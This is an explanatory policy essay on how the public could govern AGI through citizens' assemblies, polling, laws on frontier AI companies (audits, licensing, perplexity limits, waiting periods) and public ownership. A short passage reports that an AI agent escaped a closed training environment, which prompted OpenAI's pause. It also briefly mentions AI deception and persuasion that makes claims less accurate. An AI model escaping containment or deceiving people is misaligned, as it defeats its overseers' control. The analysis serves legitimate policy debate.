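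Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving citizens more authority. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would study AI for three months and then choose three model constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public. To win federal contracts, companies would have to train their models on one of the three. This would give the council leverage, since few companies would want to lose the government as a customer. But a company could turn down the contracts, and the council would have no say over whether anyone built AGI.

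### What would count as public buy-in

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes public agreement a condition for building superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments would keep in place until two conditions were met. Most scientists would have to agree that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and there would have to be "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. By July 2026, the Statement had 71,390 signatures.

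The early signatories were politically diverse. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Daron Acemoglu also signed, although he had said that people cannot all vote on the future of technology. The Statement calls for a halt until two conditions hold, which most people would call a moratorium, though the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

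A list of signatures can't show public buy-in because, as with the forms in GM Nation?, people who feel strongly are the most likely to sign. The Statement doesn't define "strong" buy-in or specify who would measure it or which country's public counts.

A poll that the institute released with the Statement offers one possible measure. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports the answers of 2,000 American adults interviewed between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm described superhuman AI as greatly exceeding the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and asked how it should be developed. It counted people as "bought in" if they chose normal business processes or development as quickly as possible, and as "not bought in" if they wanted no development, or none until it was confirmed that the technology could be made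 safe and controllable. On this measure 16 percent were bought in, 64 percent were not, and 16 percent were in between.

However, only 30 percent said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The other 34 percent counted as "not bought in" wanted proof of safety first, which is close to the Statement's first condition. If scientists reached a consensus that superintelligence was safe, buy-in could rise from 16 to about 50 percent without anyone changing their principles. Buy-in measured today is therefore weak evidence of whether the second condition would hold once the first one did.

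Campaigners can also make the same figures sound more decisive than they are. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who was unsure or chose a middle option as an opponent. The poll also let people support several approaches. Heavily regulated development was most popular, but regulation "like software", which usually means fairly light rules, came third.

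A fairer test would come after a scientific body had published its findings. People would be asked directly whether companies should now be allowed to build superintelligence, with the wording and required majority fixed years in advance. A poll could show whether opinion was stable, but the decision would be more legitimate if it came from a legislature or a referendum, ideally after a citizens' assembly like Ireland's.

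The default would matter as much as the measure. At present, companies can keep building unless a majority of legislators agrees to stop them, whereas under the Statement they could not build superintelligence unless a strong majority agreed to let them. If the public stayed evenly divided, companies would build superintelligence under the current rule, assuming it is possible, but the Statement's rule would prevent them.

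### Ignorance, manipulation and exclusion

One objection is that most people know too little about AI to decide. The same Bryson Gillette poll tested what people knew about the abilities of current AI. Among the 24 percent who got at least 12 answers right, 79 percent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the lowest scorers. So ignorance doesn't seem to explain the public's caution. But worried people may have scored better partly because the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people. And among respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46 percent supported unrestricted development.

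The decision about AGI is partly about values. Specialists can estimate how likely a model is to escape control, but they have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear for the sake of faster medical progress. The residents of Cambridge had no background in recombinant DNA research, but they learned enough about it to set sensible conditions for laboratories.

The public might also choose to delegate the decision. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations and national regulators ranked highest, while technology companies ranked fourth. Delegation only works if people trust the body that decides, and *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) points out that Americans have lost confidence in both the federal government and technology executives.

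Another danger is that AI could manipulate the debate about its future. In experiments that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI models. Extra training made some models up to about 50 percent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. A company with billions of dollars at stake could use such a model in a referendum campaign.

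AI can also help people find common ground. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind described a system that drafts statements for small groups to agree on. Participants preferred its drafts to human mediators' drafts 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But a company that wants to build AGI should not supply the mediator for a debate on whether it should be allowed to. An assembly can protect itself fairly well by meeting in person with human moderators and witnesses from both sides. Millions of voters in a referendum are much harder to protect, which is a good reason to let an assembly examine the question first.

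The exclusion of most of the world is the hardest objection to answer. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, but a failure of AGI built in California could harm everyone. A United Nations panel of 40 AI experts warned in its first report that most models come from the United States and China, and that many developing countries are effectively shut out, according to Mail.ru's *Эксперты ООН видят угрозу в сосредоточении разработок ИИ в нескольких странах*.

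A citizens' assembly can include people from around the world. In 2021 the Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people by lottery, who met online and presented their conclusions at that year's UN climate conference. Governments did not have to act on them. A country can also ban the sale of an AI system, much as it can refuse GM seed, but a ban would not protect it from a system that got out of control elsewhere. For that protection, its citizens would need a say in what happens in the countries where companies train the models, but they cannot vote there.

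## Binding the companies by law

A public decision about AGI achieves little unless the companies building it have to obey that decision. So far they have mostly set their own limits. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it revised its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

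Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless both held something back since then. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause followed an AI agent's escape from a closed training environment.

Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical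 staff to safety work.

Outsiders can check little of this. The software blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. The delay is probably real, because the company disclosed it in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished, and it kept releasing products in the meantime.

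The delay may also matter less than it sounds, because research continues while the training run waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

### Why one company cannot slow the race alone

Suppose company A would build a dangerous model in 12 months and company B in 14. If A waits six months, it delays the model by only two, because B will have built one by then. A single company can therefore delay a technology by no more than its lead over the next company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

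A company that holds back also risks losing customers, staff and influence. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that companies set themselves speed limits, with an exception if they would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is reasonable for each company, but if they all consider their rivals less cautious, none of them slows down.

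Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices can spread without a law because companies compete for staff who care about safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators, which supports his argument, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down. Amodei also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A law could slow every company it covers at the same time, so none would fall behind the others.

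### The legal tools

Transparency requirements are the least restrictive legal tool. A company above a certain size must publish how it manages risks and report serious incidents, and officials can fine it for failing to report or for making false statements. But the company can still publish an alarming report and carry on as before. It can also treat the report as paperwork. For example, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California's law alongside its main safety policy. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that measures like transparency laws were not enough.

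An audit provides an outside check on a company's claims, either at fixed intervals or before a release. A bad result only matters if a regulator or court has to act on it, and the auditor's independence depends on who pays. Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI law could use the same arrangement.

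Embedded evaluators work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, so they can examine models before a product launch or an incident. Amodei's version resembles bank supervision. A law would have to specify whom the evaluators report to and the penalties for companies that obstruct them. Under today's voluntary arrangements, the companies decide these matters themselves, and thezvi writes that they have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

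Under a licensing system, a company commits an offence if it trains or releases a model above some threshold without a regulator's permission. The company has to show that its model is safe enough, as drug companies have had to do for new drugs in the United States since 1938. A weaker version lets the company proceed unless the regulator objects. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff, because under the weaker version a project that isn't reviewed in time goes ahead instead of waiting for approval.

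Training-compute thresholds usually determine which companies the other rules apply to. They are popular because compute is easy to estimate. If a chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, then 10,000 of them reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in

10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Inspectors could compare a company's figure with its chip purchases and electricity use. But a fixed threshold misses progress that comes from better methods, like the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

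Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, when a court can order a company it finds at fault to pay damages. This gives companies a reason to be careful, but they cannot pay more than they have. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company expects to lose only $10 billion, so it has too little reason to spend money on prevention. Amodei would keep liability alongside regulation, so that a careless company could not defend itself in court by showing that it had followed the rules.

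### The laws in force

Most existing rules for the companies at the frontier are at the lighter end of this range.

| | Whom it covers | Main duties | Can officials stop a dangerous model? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Yes, once it is on the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
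| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | No | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight | No | None |

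Illinois has also enacted safeguards, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* groups them with those of California and New York. A $1 million fine means little to Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November with an $81 billion offering.

The EU's act is the strongest of these laws. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and to fine it for refusing. But the act mostly exempts models that a company uses only internally, the kind of use in which METR found the speed-up at Anthropic. California requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but the officials cannot order a company to stop.

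The US government has also halted models without an AI law. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Officials can therefore act quickly when they have the power, but export controls are designed to keep technology from foreign users and are a poor substitute for a safety law.

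### Three proposals from autumn 2026

Amodei, OpenAI and two members of Congress have each proposed going further. Amodei and OpenAI published their plans on 30 November. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September.

| | Amodei's five principles | OpenAI's evolving limits | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A government agency | Not settled, though OpenAI wants standards shared by all developers | Congress, then a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
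| What do they measure? | Dangerous abilities, compared with safeguards | Perplexity and other tests, plus how well people can monitor the model | Training compute and performance compared with people |
| What must companies do? | Assess risks, admit testers and evaluators, wait before using new models in research | Prove their safeguards before passing each threshold | Stop work above 10^25 operations until rules exist, then obtain a charter |
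| What happens on breach? | The agency can block training, internal use or release | Not stated | Up to 20 years in prison, and possible break-up of the company |
| Could companies build superintelligence? | Yes, if safeguards keep up | Yes, within limits that may rise | No |

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. Amodei's new principles would make that compulsory for companies at the frontier. These companies would have to assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, without waiting for its release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. A government agency would also set the capability levels at which a model needed better safeguards, but Amodei does not say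 what those levels should be.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports the assessments, the testing, the evaluators and the power to block models. He expects arguments over individual decisions, since nobody can yet measure these risks well, but he would still trust a government more than the companies. His main objection is to controlling models by their abilities, and he would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Zach Stein-Perlman gives the reason in a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026): if a law limits only the finished models, companies keep discovering better methods, and progress could jump as soon as the limit ends or someone steals those methods.

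In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. A cap that cut this compute to a quarter would therefore halve the rate, but four times as much labour would restore it. AI agents might supply that labour, so a cap would probably have to become stricter as they improved.

OpenAI's plan is much less detailed. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. This is a good argument for a law, but OpenAI's post doesn't propose one.

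The Sanders–Casar bill is the clearest about enforcement, but its definitions are weak. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. To apply the first definition, a court would have to decide which tasks count and whether to compare the system with an average person or an expert. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets the second definition by letting it attempt such an act.

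The pause would be easier to apply, because it depends on compute. It would also be very broad. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so the industry, which now gains from delay, would have a strong reason to want a working regulator.

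TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Casar answered Amodei's essay by saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

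### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

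In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own log-perplexity scores. OpenAI measured them on company code it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. At about 0.76, models began regularly solving long-standing problems in mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is a drop from about 2.7 to 2.1 in ordinary perplexity. Pachocki expects major new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

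OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain score until they have better ways to monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

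Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute because it reflects a company's gains in training efficiency even when its compute does not change. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee made this point in a personal capacity.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare, however, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the right word a one in four chance. The first treats the word as one token, so its log-perplexity is ln 4, or about 1.39. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a one in two chance, so its average per token is ln 2, or about 0.69. The predictions are equally good, but the second score is half the first. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models appear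 closer to any limit. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token would largely solve this, and OpenAI staff have said this adjustment is easy.

A harder problem is that perplexity only measures pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own graph, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025.

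Companies could also game the measure. Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing its useful abilities. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be easier to manipulate, though he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. Perplexity could be a useful warning sign if an independent body measured it on text that companies had never seen, but it should not be the only condition for stopping a project.

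### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's most specific idea is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to help build its successors, which he calls a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait would apply only to significantly more capable models, and a company could use them for safety work immediately. The agency could lengthen the wait. He describes Anthropic's own 14-day wait as an experiment.

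If each model takes T days to build and then has to wait W days before it can help build the next, a company can complete at most

365 / (T + W)

generations a year.

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The wait matters more as AI gets faster at building AI. A 90-day wait halves the pace if a model takes 90 days to build, but cuts it to a quarter if a model takes 30. Even if building a model took no time, a company could complete only about four generations a year. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A 14-day wait would limit the pace much less, since it would permit up to 26 generations a year.

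The calculation assumes that a company builds one model at a time, that each model needs the help of the one immediately before it, and that the wait doesn't change how much better each generation is. A company could get round these assumptions in several ways:

- It could keep working with the last model whose wait is over. If it starts a new model every 30 days and the wait is 60 days, it still finishes about 12 models a year, each with help from a model two generations older than it would otherwise have used.
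- It could make many small improvements, none large enough to count as significantly more capable.
- It could describe work on capabilities as safety research, since the two often overlap.
- It could put more improvements into each generation.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, took the first of these into account. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, they found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because the older models are only slightly worse at research. Lifland's estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait are similar. He expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers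 every small improvement.

The two estimates are not independent, since both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, and Lifland describes his own as highly uncertain. But the small effect makes sense, because a 60-day wait is unlikely to provide the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

A waiting period would give testers time to examine a model before the company uses it to help build its successor. Someone would have to check that the company was waiting. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's essay does not mention anyone checking the 14-day wait. A law could require companies to record which research projects use each model and let embedded evaluators read the records. It could also set longer waits for larger jumps in ability, so that companies would gain less by combining several improvements.

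### Who benefits from the rules

Companies that ask for regulation may want rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic can easily afford testers, evaluators and a waiting period, whereas a company trying to catch up would face the same costs with far less money. Expensive approvals for GM crops favoured large seed companies, which supports this worry. Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies, but a challenger would lose that exemption as it approached the frontier.

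The speed limit should have the opposite effect, because if only the leading companies have to wait, those behind them can catch up. Legislators who worry about regulatory capture should therefore object less to the waiting period than to high fixed costs, which they could reduce by funding audits with a levy based on revenue.

The strongest evidence for capture is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that leaked in October. Business Today, citing Politico, reports that it would have let the government stop a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster also had to be expected to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge for an order, and no other federal body could have halted a model on its own. Companies could have paid their auditors directly,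 as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Anthropic promised to revise its leaked AI safety bill after safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks later, Amodei published an essay calling for much stronger powers to block models and for a federal law that lets states go further. The company may have changed its mind after the criticism, or it may have told the public and Congress different things. Its next draft bill will be better evidence of its position than the essay.

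Others besides Anthropic want to override state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that a bipartisan House draft would have required large developers to address catastrophic risks, but would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Technology groups argue that different state rules are expensive to follow. That is a fair objection to having different reporting forms in each state, but a weak reason to remove the only American safety laws for frontier models before a federal law has been shown to work.

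### Definitions and open-weight models

A law can work despite vague definitions if it relies on measurable thresholds. Legislators could set thresholds for training compute, perplexity and dangerous abilities, and cover any model that crossed at least one. A company would find it harder to evade all three than to evade one. But the law would also cover some harmless models, so regulators would need a quick way to release them from the stricter duties.

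Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to regulate. A government can require a developer to test such a model before publishing it, but it cannot make everyone who downloads the model wait 60 days before using it in AI research, so the waiting period would have to come before publication. Rules for the original developer may also not cover people who later make the model more capable. The European Commission's guidelines partly address this by treating a company that modifies a model as its developer if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. However, changes that use far less compute can remove a model's safeguards.

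Hindustan Times asks whether developers of open-weight models would accept a limit based on perplexity. They have a commercial reason to object, because they attract users by publishing early. A country can compel developers within its borders to comply, but its citizens could still download a model published abroad.

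## Putting AGI under public ownership

A regulator can forbid a company to do something, but an owner can also decide what the company does instead and keep some of the profits. Some politicians and some AI companies therefore want the public to own a share of AI. How much control that would give the public depends on the kind of share.

### Income, votes and command

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, pays $20 billion a year in dividends, and is about to train a model that the government considers dangerous. The government might hold a non-voting stake through a fund, a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, or the whole company.

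| | 10% non-voting stake | Golden share | Full nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $2 billion | None | $20 billion |
| Can the government stop the training? | No | Yes, if the veto covers training | Yes |
| Can it order safety research instead? | No | No | Yes |
| Cost at market price | $100 billion | Little or nothing | $1 trillion |

The US government has recently tried something close to the first two. In August 2025 it invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a stake of about 10 percent, according to *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026). The shares carry votes, but the government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had accepted a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm. That share pays nothing, but it lets the president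 block certain plant closures and the transfer of jobs abroad. In September 2025 officials threatened to use it, and U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a mill in Illinois.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both income and votes. In June 2026, three months before his bill to ban superintelligence, he proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. According to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the tax bill, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies that also run other businesses would have to split them off within 90 days.

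A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and one seat would go to an expert in AI safety. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, says the commission would use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people".

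The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. At $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. But many AI companies pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its stake after ten years would be

50% × 0.95^10 ≈ 30%.

The public would then be giving up votes in exchange for income.

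Half of the shares might not give the fund half of the votes. At Anthropic, a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. If the fund received half of the ordinary shares but not that one, it would have about 25 percent of the vote. Shareholders also don't usually vote on whether to train a model. They elect directors, who appoint the managers who decide, so board seats would be much more useful for safety than voting shares. The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity* reported before the bill came out that the government would get equal representation on company boards, but the summary of the bill mentions only voting shares.

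A fund that owned half of every leading company would gain nothing when one of them took customers from another, so it would have less reason than ordinary investors to want them to race. Some evidence suggests that shared ownership weakens competition. The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that it had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent, though other economists dispute this. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, objects that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives at consumers' expense. Consumers probably would pay more, but people who fear a race to AGI hope for slower competition.

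However, the yearly payments would give people a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. If a pause in training cut the companies' value by a fifth, everyone's payment would fall by about $200, so voters who now want AI to slow down might become less keen.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026). Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Trump could still veto it if a Democratic Congress passed it.

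Other proposals offer the public only income. Ziady reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake if other AI companies do the same. The shares would go into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that the commerce secretary preferred a sovereign wealth fund, while the treasury secretary wanted to put the shares into "Trump Accounts", savings accounts for children. They disagreed about who should get the money, but neither plan, as reported, would have given the public a say in what the companies build.

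### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a much more ambitious effort, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a military programme under an army general. The commission's version would have relied on large, long-term government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so the government would have paid for AGI without necessarily owning it.

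Congress did not create such a programme. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI models from private companies. But its purpose is to speed up scientific research, and the companies still decide how to develop their own models.

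Cost is one reason to doubt that a government would build AGI from scratch. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or over $30 billion in today's money, whereas companies now commit hundreds of billions of dollars to AI every year. Taking over an existing company would also be expensive. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion when its shares began trading in November, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), and the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Sanders avoids paying compensation by calling his plan a tax, but companies would argue in court that it was a seizure.

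Most polls on AGI are about whether anyone should build it. A government that adopted a national project would already have decided that somebody should, because the project's purpose would be to reach AGI before China.

### Influence without shares

Governments can gain a lot of control over AI companies without owning them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, describes a scenario in which governments under pressure from foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment so that they can grow faster. The companies then become so important to national security that the state absorbs them as public-private partnerships. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely worst case, and he worries that the merged companies and governments would have extraordinary power over everyone else.

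Events in 2026 resemble the early part of his account. The White House used export controls against two Anthropic models and, according to a source quoted by Ziady, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners. Officials got a say over who could use the most advanced models, while Intel's largest shareholder has no such say over who can use Intel's chips.

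But they also used their influence for purposes other than safety. In a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the company wanted stricter limits than the state did. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Talks broke down in February, and the government designated the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

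This kind of control can be fast and strong, but the public has little part in it. Officials negotiate case by case, often in private, and Congress has not voted on the conditions they set.

### Public models beside the private ones

A government can also pay for its own models and leave private companies alone. Switzerland did this with Apertus, released in September 2025. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on a publicly funded machine in Lugano. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, which leading companies keep secret. Anyone can adapt the model or study how they built it. The developers also included many languages that commercial models handle badly.

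Apertus is much smaller than the leading models. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter (each adjustable number in the model) and each token of text. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about one-sixteenth of the threshold in California's law.

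Public models give schools, hospitals and governments an alternative to a few foreign companies. Building them also trains people who understand how to build AI and do not work for those companies, and regulators badly need such people. But public models cannot stop anyone else from building AGI. If a public model reached the frontier, publishing its weights would be as risky as publishing those of a private company's frontier model.

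### Companies that promise to serve the public

Anthropic and OpenAI both say their corporate structures already protect the public. Each is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity".

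This duty is weak on its own. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* explains that the board decides how to weigh the interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. Both companies have therefore added a second body that chooses directors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
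|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors? | The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of seven; the founders effectively choose three | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Who chooses the people who choose? | The trustees elect their successors | The Foundation's board elects its successors |
| Can that body veto a model's release? | No, it can only replace directors | Yes, through its safety committee |
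| Who can change the arrangement? | All seven founders together with a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust | The Foundation, though it has made commitments to two states |

Anthropic's trust has five members with no financial interest in the company. It holds a special class of shares that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove most of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

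A majority of the seven founders directs the single share with 50.1 percent of the vote and uses it to elect the remaining directors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the share. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board then splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

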